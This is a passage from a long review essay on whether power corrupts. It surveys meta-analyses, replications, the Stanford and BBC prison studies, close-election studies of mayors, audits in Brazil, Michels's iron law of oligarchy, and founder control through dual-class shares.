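| Silence, withdrawal, loafing, compliance | −0.24 |

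A correlation of 0.19 is small. If a researcher split people into a more powerful half and a less powerful half, about 56% of the more powerful people would be in the half that behaved worse, compared with 44% of the less powerful. Even this gap overstates the case for corruption, because the bad behaviour measured includes competing, which is often harmless. Power is linked about as strongly to speaking up and innovating, so these figures fit Sabey's caffeine comparison at least as well as they fit Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt.

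Wei and Jiao also found that people's sense of their own power accounted for about 89% of what power explained about the bolder kinds of behaviour, and their actual position for 11%. They had predicted this, reasoning that power people do not notice will not change how they act. But they counted recall tasks and questionnaires about feeling powerful as measures of the sense of power. Someone who feels confident that day, or who has guessed the hypothesis, may rate herself as both powerful and outspoken. The 11% figure for actual position is more directly relevant to directors and ministers.

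Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, looked specifically at misconduct, in 132 samples. Power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. They trace part of both relationships to how people think about moral questions, and this indirect effect was stronger for status than for power. Both indirect effects were stronger in cultures that accept large inequalities of power. One plausible reason power and status differ is that a respected person can lose her standing by behaving badly, whereas someone who controls a budget keeps it until she is removed. If so, the most worrying post is one with a lot of power and little respect, like that of a clerk who decides which claims to pay this month. Xuhua Wei worked on both meta-analyses, so they are not fully independent.

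*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) examined helping, giving and cooperating, whereas Zhang and Wei studied harm. Zhu, He and Sun pooled 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in which researchers had temporarily made people feel powerful. On average, feeling powerful had no significant effect on these behaviors. But individual results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and they found two factors that helped to explain the variation.

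Effects here are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ. Power raised the behaviour by 0.75 when other people could see it, which would put the average powerful person ahead of roughly 77% of the comparison group. When nobody could see, the estimate was −0.37, with a margin of error that just includes zero. Power also raised helping by 0.72 when the appeal stressed what the helper would gain, but had no effect when it stressed other people's needs. It made no difference whether researchers gave participants control over something or asked them to recall having it.

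The three pooled results are therefore compatible. Sabey and his colleagues found that powerful people act more freely, Zhang and Wei found that some of this action is dishonest, and Zhu and her colleagues found that it is generous mainly when generosity benefits the powerful person. The same person can both help and cheat, as when a manager pads her expenses but gives a lot at the firm's charity auction. The studies used overlapping methods but measured different behaviour. The result on visibility also matches the Bonn game, in which strong punishers abused their position less when the others could see what they contributed.

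However, the visible-helping estimate rests on only ten results from four papers. Two of the papers, one of them unpublished, list experiments with the same group sizes and percentages of women, so Zhu and her colleagues may have counted the same data twice. More than a dozen entries in their list of results have a minus sign next to a margin of error that lies entirely above zero. Either the sign or the margin must be a misprint, and if it is the sign, the average is higher than they reported. A further complication is that in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), power encouraged helping even though helping could not raise the helper's status.

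### What pooling cannot repair

Averaging studies removes errors that point in different directions, but not a bias the studies share. Suppose power has no effect, and 200 teams each compare 50 people who recall having power with 50 who do not. By luck, about five teams will get a significant result in the expected direction, with an average effect of nearly half a standard deviation. If journals publish all five and only five of the other 195, the average effect in a meta-analysis of the ten papers will be about 0.23 standard deviations. Adding more papers chosen in the same way would make that figure look more certain without bringing it closer to zero.

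Zhu and her colleagues searched for unpublished work. A third of their results were unpublished, and these did not differ significantly from the rest. That helps with selective publication but not with demand effects, because a participant who guesses the hypothesis behaves the same way whether or not the study is published. Pooling doesn't make up for missing control groups either, because combining studies that compare only high power with low power still provides no comparison with a group given neither.

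Research on priming, in which psychologists expose people to a subtle cue and look for a change in behaviour, shows how misleading it can be to pool the results of many studies. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) note that a recent, comprehensive meta-analysis judged the effect to be real even after correcting for bias. They collected 70 close replications. Of the 18 whose teams included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations.

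Those replications covered priming in general, and the recall task is far less subtle than most primes, so their result does not show that the recall task fails. It counts more directly against the experiments by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, who cued power with words and a professor's chair. Their finding that power makes communal people more responsible needs independent replication before anybody relies on it.

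### Failed replications, a fraud and a defence

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested a claim that recalling power makes people much better at golf and darts. The original effects were about 0.7 standard deviations. Across four replications with 603 people, two using golf putts and two using an online tracing task, they found an effect of 0.09, which chance could easily produce. In the first replication, independent judges rated the power group's essays as far more powerful than the others', but the writers reported feeling hardly any more in charge during the events they described, so writing the essays may not have made them feel powerful.

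Something similar happened with "power posing", the claim that standing in an expansive posture changes hormones and makes people take more risks. Khademi and her colleagues report that replications found an effect only on how powerful people said they felt. Golf and posture have little to do with corruption, but in both cases large effects found in small samples shrank when other teams used bigger samples.

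*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010), the study that comes closest to Acton's claim, reported five experiments. In the first, powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless ones did, but cheated more themselves. In the next three, the powerful judged other people's wrongdoing more strictly than their own. In the last, participants whose power was illegitimate judged themselves more strictly than others. This study has a different problem. Its second author, the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, admitted in 2011 that he had invented data for many of his publications. The university committees that investigated his work cleared this paper, so it would be unfair to treat it as fabricated, but the result could still be wrong. The committees also criticised careless and selective handling of data more widely in the field. And the first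 experiment mainly compared the powerful with the powerless, which cannot by itself show whether power increased hypocrisy or powerlessness reduced it.

Joris Lammers, the first author, has since defended the recall task. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue that the task works when the memory comes easily but can fail or backfire when it does not. Someone who struggles to think of a time when she had power may conclude that she is not a powerful person. Replications might then have failed because their participants had few such memories.

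Lammers and his colleagues tested this in four online experiments. In one, 100 Americans answered a question from the hypocrisy paper about how acceptable it is to speed when late for an appointment. Among people who had found it easy to remember, those who recalled having power rated speeding 1.3 points more acceptable on a seven-point scale than those who recalled lacking it. Among people who had found it hard, the difference was reversed, though it could have been due to chance. In the last experiment, the researchers set the difficulty by asking for either two memories or eight.

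The idea is reasonable, but the same experiment can also count as a failed replication. Over all 100 people, recalling power made no significant difference to how they judged speeding. Difficulty in remembering cannot explain much of that, because the average participant rated the ease of remembering at about five out of seven, and at that level the effect was still too small to tell from chance. A second experiment, on disobeying a landlord, had the same result. In three of the four experiments, participants rated the ease of remembering only after answering the main question, so their answers could have influenced the rating. To support the defence, an independent team would have to predict in advance that the effect will appear among people who find remembering easy, and then find it there.

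### The prison experiments

The most famous study of power in psychology is now more interesting as history than as evidence. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, turned a basement corridor into a mock prison and assigned healthy young men at random to be guards or prisoners. The guards made prisoners do push-ups, took away their mattresses, woke them for roll calls at night and shut some in a closet. Several prisoners became so distressed that Zimbardo released them early, and he ended the experiment after six of the planned fourteen days. He and his colleagues concluded that the situation had made ordinary men cruel by giving them a guard's role and power over other people. Textbooks repeated this for decades, and in 2004 Zimbardo drew on it when he testified for an American guard who had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

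The French researcher Thibault Le Texier examined the Stanford prison experiment's archives and interviewed participants. In a 2019 paper in *American Psychologist*, he reported that the researchers had briefed the guards on how to treat the prisoners, and that many of the rules came from a mock prison Stanford students had run a few months earlier. One of those students served as the experiment's warden and was recorded urging a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards did not know they were subjects and thought they were helping to run the experiment. Le Texier also found that the researchers had collected their data incompletely and selectively.

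The Stanford guards were therefore in much the same position as participants in a recall task who have guessed the hypothesis, except that the researchers had told the guards far more about what they wanted. Zimbardo replied that nobody had told the guards to be cruel, and that asking them to be firm did not account for the humiliations they invented. That is a fair point about the worst guards, but others treated the prisoners decently, which is hard to explain if the role alone was enough to make people cruel. At most, the experiment shows that some people will mistreat others when those in charge encourage it and tell them it serves a good purpose.

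In December 2001 the British psychologists Alex Haslam and Steve Reicher ran a mock prison of their own for the BBC, with five guards and ten prisoners, and gave the guards much less direction. The guards were uneasy about their authority and could not agree on how to use it, while the prisoners grew more united. On the sixth day some prisoners broke out of their cells and the guards' regime collapsed. Prisoners and guards then set up a commune in which everyone was equal. It soon faltered, and a few men began planning a harsher regime with themselves in charge. The psychologists stopped the study on the eighth day.

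Haslam and Reicher concluded that people do not take on a role automatically, and that they use power harshly when they identify with a group and believe in its aims. This fits Guinote's idea that power strengthens whatever goal the holder already has. Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. He had a point about the cameras, because the men knew that the BBC would broadcast what they did, and a guard who expects his family and employer to watch has a strong reason to be gentle. This one group of fifteen therefore cannot show how the same men would have behaved in private.

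## What happens to politicians in office

Close elections come nearer to assigning power at random than most other ways of getting it. A candidate who wins by twenty points probably differs from the loser in many ways, and her town probably differs from towns that would have rejected her. But when two candidates for mayor finish a dozen votes apart, rain on polling day or a late news story may have decided the result. Researchers who collect hundreds of such contests can compare what the winners and losers do next, as if chance had sorted them into two groups. Unlike laboratory participants, the winners hold real power for years.

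### Elections as lotteries

Economists call the method a regression discontinuity design. As *Regression Discontinuity Design with Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2025) sets out, it assumes that the outcome being measured would otherwise change smoothly with vote share around the winning line, so a sudden jump there must come from winning. Even if popular candidates are also good at business, so that wealth rises steadily with vote share, someone who got 50.1% of the vote should end up about as rich as someone who got 49.9%. If the narrow winners are clearly richer, the gap comes from holding office.

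The comparison fails if some candidates can rig a close race in their favour, for instance by stuffing ballot boxes when they expect a narrow result. Researchers therefore look for a suspicious number of narrow wins, and check whether the winners and their towns already differed from the losers and theirs before the vote. Even when these checks find no problem, the comparison has limits. Close contests happen where the opposition is strong, so the results may not apply to a mayor with no serious rivals. As in Helen's lottery for headships, the winners get pay and respect along with power. A gap between the groups may also partly reflect the effect of losing on the defeated candidates.

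Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election and had them play games that measure reciprocity, the habit of repaying what others do for you. In a typical game of this kind, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Holding office made the politicians more reciprocal.

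This is some of the most direct field evidence that office changes people, but the change is not the one that theories of power predict. Magee and Smith argue that powerful people can forget about others without losing much. An elected politician can't, because she needs colleagues to vote for her proposals and officials to carry them out, and people who never return favours soon stop receiving them.

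Whether the change is welcome depends on who did the favour. Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity underlies vote-trading between legislators and help for constituents, but also the sale of public resources for private money. A councillor who feels bound to repay all her supporters will get a road mended for the voters who trusted her, but she will also give the contract to the builder who paid for her posters. Bribery depends on reciprocity even more than honest politics does, because no court will enforce a bribe, so the person who pays one has to trust the official to deliver.

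Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay found in a laboratory election that leaders felt some obligation to the voters who had elected them. Wanting to win again may have limited this obligation without removing it, presumably because a leader who needs more votes next time has to please other people too. The Zambian result therefore favours the view that holding power changes people, but it doesn't show that the change is for the worse, because the games measured a disposition that honest and corrupt politicians both need.

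### Another term in an Italian town hall

Relationships based on favours take time to build, so their effects should grow with a politician's years in office. *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017) tests this on contracts that Italian towns awarded for roads, schools and other public works between 2000 and 2005. Town engineers set a maximum price for each job, and firms bid by offering a percentage discount on that price. An official appointed by the mayor runs the auction.

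Coviello and Gagliarducci compared towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor narrowly lost to a newcomer. The comparison covered 12,687 auctions under 2,268 mayors.

| Outcome | Average | Change with an extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bidding | 21 | −11.5% |
| Winning discount | 12.9% | −5.7% |
| Chance that a firm from the same region wins | 71% | +5% |
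| Largest share of a term's contracts going to one firm | 23% | +25.6% |

The changes are relative to the averages, so the most successful firm's share would rise from about 23% of the contracts to about 29%. The smaller discount adds a modest €3,400 or so, about 0.6%, to the cost of an average €540,000 project. When Coviello and Gagliarducci plotted the raw results, only the fall in bidders and the rise in repeat winners were visible as jumps at the winning line. The effects on price and on local winners appeared only in the statistical model.

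Two findings count against the kinder explanation, that experienced mayors know which builders do good work and pay a little more for them. Where Coviello and Gagliarducci had data on delays, long-serving mayors' projects ran later. Tenure also raised what towns paid for goods and services, whose quality varies less than that of a new school.

They think that mayors and a few local firms gradually learn to collude, although they have no direct evidence of misconduct. The pattern fits collusion better than a decline in character, because contracts went increasingly to the same firms and to firms nearby, whereas a mayor who had only become less honest might sell them to anyone. New mayors were also more likely to replace the official who ran the auctions, so a change of mayor may break up old arrangements as well as give the new mayor control of the process.

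Flattery and complacency could still produce some of the same results. A mayor in her ninth year may put less effort into attracting bidders, and local firms will win more often if outsiders stop bidding. It would help to know what happens to prices when a favoured builder retires but the mayor stays. Prices should improve if connections are to blame, and stay the same if the mayor herself has changed.

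The close elections in this study also match towns better than they match mayors. Mayors starting another term had already won an election and held the post, while most of the newcomers who beat sitting mayors had not. The re-elected mayors were also older. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore made a second comparison, using a reform of March 1993 that limited mayors to two terms but did not count terms that had begun earlier. Mayors first elected shortly before the reform could serve two more terms, while those first elected shortly after it could serve only one more. This comparison gave similar results, which makes it less likely that they are due to some peculiarity of close races.

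The Italian evidence seems to support the explanation based on opportunity, with opportunities for corruption growing over time. A mayor and a builder who have done business for eight years have less reason to fear that one of them will talk, so a deal that would have been too risky in the first year may become safe, even if neither has become a worse person.

### The last term in Brazil

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so only those in their first term can seek re-election. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each to check how it had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) uses the reports on 496 towns to calculate how much of the audited money went on fraudulent contracts, inflated invoices and theft. In Itapetinga, for example, the administration advertised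 contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm belonging to the mayor's brother bid in time.

Corruption accounted for about 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors. The share was about 27% lower under mayors who could still win re-election, a difference of about US$55,000 in a typical town.

Ferraz and Finan explain the gap with a small model. Some politicians are corrupt, meaning they would steal if it paid, and each of them is offered a bribe in each term. Taking a bribe in the first term means losing the next election, so a corrupt mayor accepts only if the bribe is worth more to her than a second term. In the second term she has no re-election to lose, so she accepts any bribe. Suppose 50 out of 100 new mayors are corrupt, and 35 of them turn down the first bribe because it is worth less to them than a second term. The other 15 steal, and the voters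 remove them. Of the 85 who return, 35 now steal. The elections have cut the share of corrupt mayors from 50% to 41%, but the share of mayors who steal has risen from 15% to 41%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a mayor could be honest for four years and start stealing in the fifth without any change of character, just as the acting head behaves well until the firm confirms her in the post.

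Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in other ways, and Ferraz and Finan tested whether several of these explained the gap. The gap was at least as large when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, which suggests that it doesn't come from second-term mayors being more skilled politicians. It also remained when they included only first-term mayors who had already served as mayors or local legislators, which suggests that it doesn't come from mayors learning to steal with practice. In the 328 towns where the sitting mayor had stood again, a comparison based on close elections put the gap at between 2.8 and 4.7 percentage points, though there were too few towns for a precise estimate.

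The best evidence for their explanation is that first-term and second-term mayors behaved much alike in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, mayors who could win re-election were less corrupt by 9 percentage points. If holding power had gradually corrupted the mayors, local media would not be expected to close this gap. Ferraz and Finan also counted irregularities that voters would not notice or care about, such as badly stored medicines, or contracts that had too few bidders but still delivered what the town paid for. First-term and second-term mayors had about the same number of these.

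Elections can therefore restrain only the misconduct that voters can see and care about. Evidence from Colombia fits this. Officials there can avoid a more open tender by keeping a contract just under the small-purchase limit. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) reports that, in the third of towns with the closest mayoral elections, the excess of municipal contracts just under the limit was 44 times the number otherwise expected. In the third with the most lopsided elections, it was 51 times. That gap is too small to suggest that a strong rival does much to discipline a mayor. Some officials probably split contracts only to save paperwork, but hardly any voters would know either way.

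### Long tenure and the loss of hope

More time in office looks harmful in Italy, but in Brazil mayors steal most in the term when they can no longer seek re-election. Term limits therefore involve a trade-off, because a limit that cuts off the connections mayors build in office also creates a final term of this kind.

Coviello and Gagliarducci could partly separate the effect of time in office from that of the term limit, because the 1993 reform let some mayors stand again but not others with the same experience. Facing the limit did not make Italian mayors worse on average. Their auctions attracted about 10% more bidders, local firms won less often, and the final price was no different. This is probably because the limit did not end their careers. Of the mayors who faced it, 46% later won another post in the same town, such as a seat on the council, and 6% won one at a higher level. Mayors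 at their limit ran better auctions than others in large cities, where the chance of moving up was greater, and worse ones in small cities.

Brazilian mayors had weaker career prospects. Of those in their second term in 2001–2004, only 12% won the mayor's office back in 2008, and about 9% ran for higher office. The findings from the two countries are therefore more consistent than they seem. Politicians build up connections over time and have little left to lose when their careers are about to end, and either can be a problem. Coviello and Gagliarducci cite research that found both effects in Mexico, where firms' unofficial payments were highest when politicians had either short or long political horizons.

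An extra term in office raised the cost of Italian public works by about 0.6%, while the last term in Brazil raised the share of money lost to corruption by two or three percentage points. These figures only suggest which problem is bigger, because the Italian one measures prices, the Brazilian one measures fraud that auditors found, and the two countries have very different courts and newspapers. By one estimate that accounts for both effects, term limits for American state governors leave voters about 6% worse off overall.

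A town may be able to avoid both problems. If collusion depends on a familiar official running the auctions, moving that official every few years would disrupt it, and the mayor would still have an election to worry about. Some restraints work even on a politician who will never run for election again.

### Auditors and prosecutors

The Brazilian lottery picked some towns more than once, which let researchers measure an audit's effect years later. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns facing their first audit with towns audited before. Because the draw was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects. Previously audited towns had 8% less corruption, and an audit made later legal action against corruption 20% more likely.

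Every town in a state had the same chance of being drawn in the next lottery, whether or not it had been audited before. Avis and colleagues think a past audit still made a difference because mayors did not know how great the risk was, as the number of lotteries varied a great deal from year to year, and being audited taught them to take it seriously. Towns also learned from one another. Where a town had local media, each additional audited neighbour reduced its corruption by about 7.5%. When the radio announced in 2010 that the federal police had arrested the mayor of Satubinha over diverted funds, a political blog reported that the mayor of a neighbouring town had left in a small plane.

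Audits could reduce corruption by helping voters remove corrupt mayors, or by making mayors afraid of the voters or the courts. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the reduction. That estimate depends on a model of how mayors and voters behave, but the increase in prosecutions supports it. Courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009, and a conviction bars a person from office for at least five years. In their simulations, raising the chance of an audit by a tenth would reduce corruption by about 15% among first-term mayors and 9% among second-term mayors, who no longer face re-election but can still go to prison.

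The 8% reduction understates the effect of auditing, because the towns in the comparison group also knew that auditors might come. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment in which the Brazilian government warned 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about a fifth. But they also describe audits in Puerto Rico whose effect on corruption faded in later rounds. Some of the decline in such cases may come from politicians learning when to be careful.

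This evidence favours the view that a lack of accountability is what corrupts politicians. Audited mayors behaved better afterwards, although their powers had not changed. The audits did not reduce plain mismanagement, which suggests that mayors were responding to the threat of punishment and had not become more conscientious in general.

### Do politicians get rich?

To test whether office makes politicians richer, Bastos (2025), in *The Private Gains from Political Office*, compared the declared wealth of Brazilian mayors who narrowly won with that of the runners-up. The average mayor gained only modestly. But in towns with weak institutions, winners' wealth grew 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year faster than that of the runners-up. These figures come from politicians' own disclosures, so they probably miss the money a corrupt mayor would take most care to hide.

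*On the Returns to Holding Political Office* (Berg, 2020) compared people who had just won a seat in Swedish local government with others from the same party who had just missed one. Winning a seat brought no financial gain in the short or long run. By contrast, *Dynamic Returns to Political Tenure* found that Dutch members of parliament between 1848 and 1917 died richer than the candidates they had narrowly beaten, by several years' salary. But the gain came from their first two terms, and better careers explain it more plausibly than money made in office. If politicians became steadily greedier with time, they should have gained more from later terms.

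More power can even mean less favouritism. *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms* (Do, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines close elections to the US Congress and finds that a narrow win lowered the share prices of companies connected to the winner through former classmates by 1.9% to 3.2%. Do and colleagues attribute this to the greater media scrutiny that members of Congress face, and tested the idea using the spread of Craigslist, which took classified advertising away from local newspapers. A politician in a less visible post may have been more useful to his friends. Across all these studies, the effect of office on conduct varies so much with the surrounding institutions that a general tendency of power to corrupt would be hard to detect.

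### Who wants to work for the state

Close elections can also reveal selection. Swiss federal legislators sat on company boards far more often than other people between 1931 and 2015, but Luechinger, Schelker and Schmid (2025) found in *Do Firms Hire Politicians as Directors?* that winning a close race explains at most a small part of the difference. Most of it must come from the kind of people who stand for parliament and do well.

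That does not show whether they are honest. Economists have tested the honesty of people who want government jobs, mostly students who have not yet had one. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private, and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals above 173, which luck alone would produce only about 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. Students who gave less to charity in another task also tended to prefer government jobs.

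Cheating at dice may not predict corruption in office, so Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance Hanna and another colleague had tracked through surprise visits in a separate study. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, which makes the dice task a meaningful but weak measure. Direct questions about bribery predicted neither the nurses' absences nor their dice scores, which suggests that employers should not rely on such questions to screen applicants.

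Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite in Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world. They asked law, economics and political science students in Copenhagen to guess the results of dice rolls, and the students reported each guess after seeing the result. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

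A simple rule from Hanna and Wang helps to reconcile the two results. A graduate prefers the government if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

where k is the government salary, g is what she gains on top of it from serving the public (P) and from corruption (C), and f(A) is what a private employer would pay someone of her ability. Suppose the government pays 100 and a private firm pays 130. In a country where officials can expect 50 in bribes, a dishonest graduate chooses the government, because 150 is more than 130. Where there are no bribes, she chooses the firm, and the government gets graduates who value public service at more than 30.

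Barfort and colleagues asked Danish students to choose between public and private jobs at different wages, and higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. The same arithmetic explains this result. In the example, a government salary of 135 would attract the dishonest graduate even without bribes. Becker and Stigler's remedy of paying officials enough that they fear dismissal may therefore make serving officials more honest but attract less honest applicants, at least in a country where corruption is already fairly low.

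Selection into public service is real, but it can run in either direction and seems to depend on what the job offers a dishonest person. It also looks smaller than supporters of the selection argument suppose. In the earlier invented example, would-be abusers were three times as likely as others to apply for power. If the Indian figure of 6.3% applied instead, differences in who applies would alone raise their share from 10% to less than 11%. The dice measure is crude, so the true difference is probably larger, and a few very dishonest people could matter more than the average. However, a study of 60 Indonesian students found no link between bribery in a game and wanting a government job. All of these students were only stating a preference, but Hanna and Wang collected their students' contact details so that researchers could later find out which of them had joined the government.

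## How power concentrates in large organisations, and what their heads do with it

Brazilian mayors must leave after two terms, and voters can remove them after one. Heads of parties, unions and companies often stay for decades, although the rules usually allow members or shareholders to replace them. The German sociologist Robert Michels tried to explain why in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which he had belonged to from 1902 to 1907. The party was committed to equality and, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), was the first socialist party in the world with a million members. Michels thought that if a few officials ran even that party, a few would end up running any large organisation.

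### How officials become hard to remove

*Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from Michels's book, starts from the fact that ten thousand people cannot meet regularly and settle things by discussion. They have to appoint delegates, and early labour organisations kept theirs under tight control. Some English trade unions chose them by lot or in rotation. In Italian farm workers' leagues, the leader needed four-fifths of the votes, and the negotiator needed written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that everyone would learn enough bookkeeping to take over.

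These arrangements broke down as the work became more difficult. A union's negotiator had to know the law, and a socialist member of parliament had to understand taxation and foreign policy. The work required full-time, salaried officials, who after a few years knew far more about the organisation's business than members who worked in factories. Michels thought a leader's power came mainly from being indispensable. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with their rank and file about a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them.

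Once established, the officials also controlled most of the means members could have used to replace them. The German party's leaders pressed dissenting colleagues to give up independent journals and write for the official papers, which the leaders ran. The leaders also had paid posts to offer, so ambitious workers had good reason to stay on good terms with them. Of 141 students at the party's school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it straight after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour. In many towns the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and members rarely objected or even noticed.

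Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", now known as the iron law of oligarchy (rule by a few). He believed that holding office changed people, and that long-serving delegates came to see their posts as their own property. But he gave more weight to the practical needs of the organisation. On his account, a union that replaced all its officials with more modest ones would have the same problem again within a few years. His argument is about how power concentrates. It leaves open whether leaders then use that power badly, since a union secretary whom nobody can remove may still negotiate good wages.

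The term "iron law" is too strong. Michels claimed that leaders' power grows in proportion to the organisation, but he supported this with examples and measured neither power nor size. He also relied on national stereotypes, such as a German need to take orders. He conceded that rival leaders can topple the old ones, and that the labour movement keeps producing people who ask "Why?" about every institution. Jacobin accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties, which is easier to defend.

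### The printers who kept two parties

The best-known exception is the International Typographical Union, the printers' union of North America. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset studied it in the early 1950s with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published the results as *Union Democracy* in 1956. Lipset (1988) recalled that he had found Michels the best guide to why movements for equality so often dropped their ideals once they had some power. But the printers' union, as AcaWiki's *Union democracy* describes, had two active political parties that competed for its offices in free elections, and the winners often changed.

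Lipset and his colleagues interviewed ordinary members, shop chairmen and the leaders of both union parties in New York. They sampled whole workplaces to compare men of similar background in large and small shops. The basic sample had only 434 men, but the differences between workplaces were large and consistent. How much a printer took part in union politics depended on where he worked as well as on what he was like.

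Several conditions kept the union's elections competitive. Printers often worked nights and so spent much of their free time with one another, in clubs and sports teams that the union's officials did not run. There they could learn to organise and hear about the leadership from people other than the leaders. The union had also grown out of strong local unions that guarded their independence, so the head office never controlled all the money and jobs. Because printing was a well-paid, respected craft, a president who lost an election could go back to the print shop without losing much income or standing.

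This last condition is hard to reconcile with Becker and Stigler's remedy for corruption, which was to make a post so valuable that its holder would not risk losing it. A valuable post discourages a purchasing officer from taking bribes if somebody else decides whether she keeps it. But a union president who can influence the election can instead protect his post by making sure that nobody can run against him.

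The printers' union shows that a large organisation can stay democratic, but that the conditions for it are demanding. Lipset and his colleagues thought few other unions met them, and they were almost as pessimistic as Michels about the rest.

### Control without ownership

In a company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive and can dismiss her. A shareholder with 0.01% of a large company has little reason to study its affairs, so full-time managers gain much the same advantages as Michels's party officials. Some founders go further and keep control through a special class of shares that carry ten or even twenty votes each, while selling one-vote shares to the public.

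If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each of hers carries *k* votes and everyone else's carry one, then

her share of the votes = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With 15% of the shares and ten votes each, she has 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.85), or about 64% of the votes.

| Founder's share of the company | Votes at 1 a share | Votes at 10 a share | Votes at 20 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 51% |
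| 10% | 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 15% | 15% | 64% | 78% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 83% |

She has a majority of the votes whenever *s* is greater than 1 / (k + 1), which is about 9.1% at ten votes a share. The founder with 15% could therefore sell more than a third of her holding and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

The gap between votes and ownership also makes self-dealing cheaper. Suppose this founder gets the company to spend £10 million on something that benefits only her and is worth £10 million to her. As a shareholder she bears 15% of the cost, or £1.5 million, so she comes out £8.5 million ahead. With ordinary shares she would need more than half the company to be equally safe from dismissal, and the same spending would then cost her more than £5 million.

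Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a current example. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chairman and chief executive, and he controls 99.8% of the shares that carry ten votes each and 60.8% of all votes. He controls about 13.5% of the shares, though, based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The board classes the other eleven directors it nominated in 2026 as independent, but each needs his votes to be elected.

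PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a proposal in which some investors asked the company to move to one vote per share and suggested phasing out the special shares within about seven years. Some holders of ordinary shares do not vote at annual meetings, and based on the attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after the meeting in May, Zuckerberg's shares carried about 66% of the votes present. A proposal he opposed could therefore get at most 34%. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected all the outside proposals, but given these numbers, the result is weak evidence of what the other shareholders wanted.

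Elon Musk's control of SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired his AI firm xAI in February 2026, goes further. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would have about 82.4% of the votes after the company's first public sale of shares, and holders of the shares that carry ten votes each would alone elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) adds that only those holders could remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. He would hold most of the ten-vote shares, so no one could remove him without his votes. SpaceX also planned to use the Nasdaq stock exchange's exemptions for companies controlled by one holder, which need not have a majority of independent directors but must still have an independent audit committee to oversee the accounts and the outside auditor.

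### Boards that owe their seats to the chief executive

Most chief executives own too few shares to win a vote, but dismissal is rare for them too. The economist Lucian Taylor estimated in 2010 that large American companies had dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year. His model could explain so low a rate only if directors acted as though replacing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He thought only a small part of this was a real cost to the company, and most of it reflected the executives' hold on their posts. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because boards often let a failing chief executive retire. Even so, because dismissal is rare, chief executives have time to influence who sits on the board.

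Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, tested whether this matters for misconduct. They followed 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006 and identified 309 frauds in which the authorities or investors had named the chief executive. For each company and year, they calculated the share of directors, and of the four most senior executives below the chief executive, who had got their posts during her tenure. They reasoned that people who owe her their jobs may be loyal to her and slower to object. But familiar colleagues might also warn her off a scheme she had not realised was illegal.

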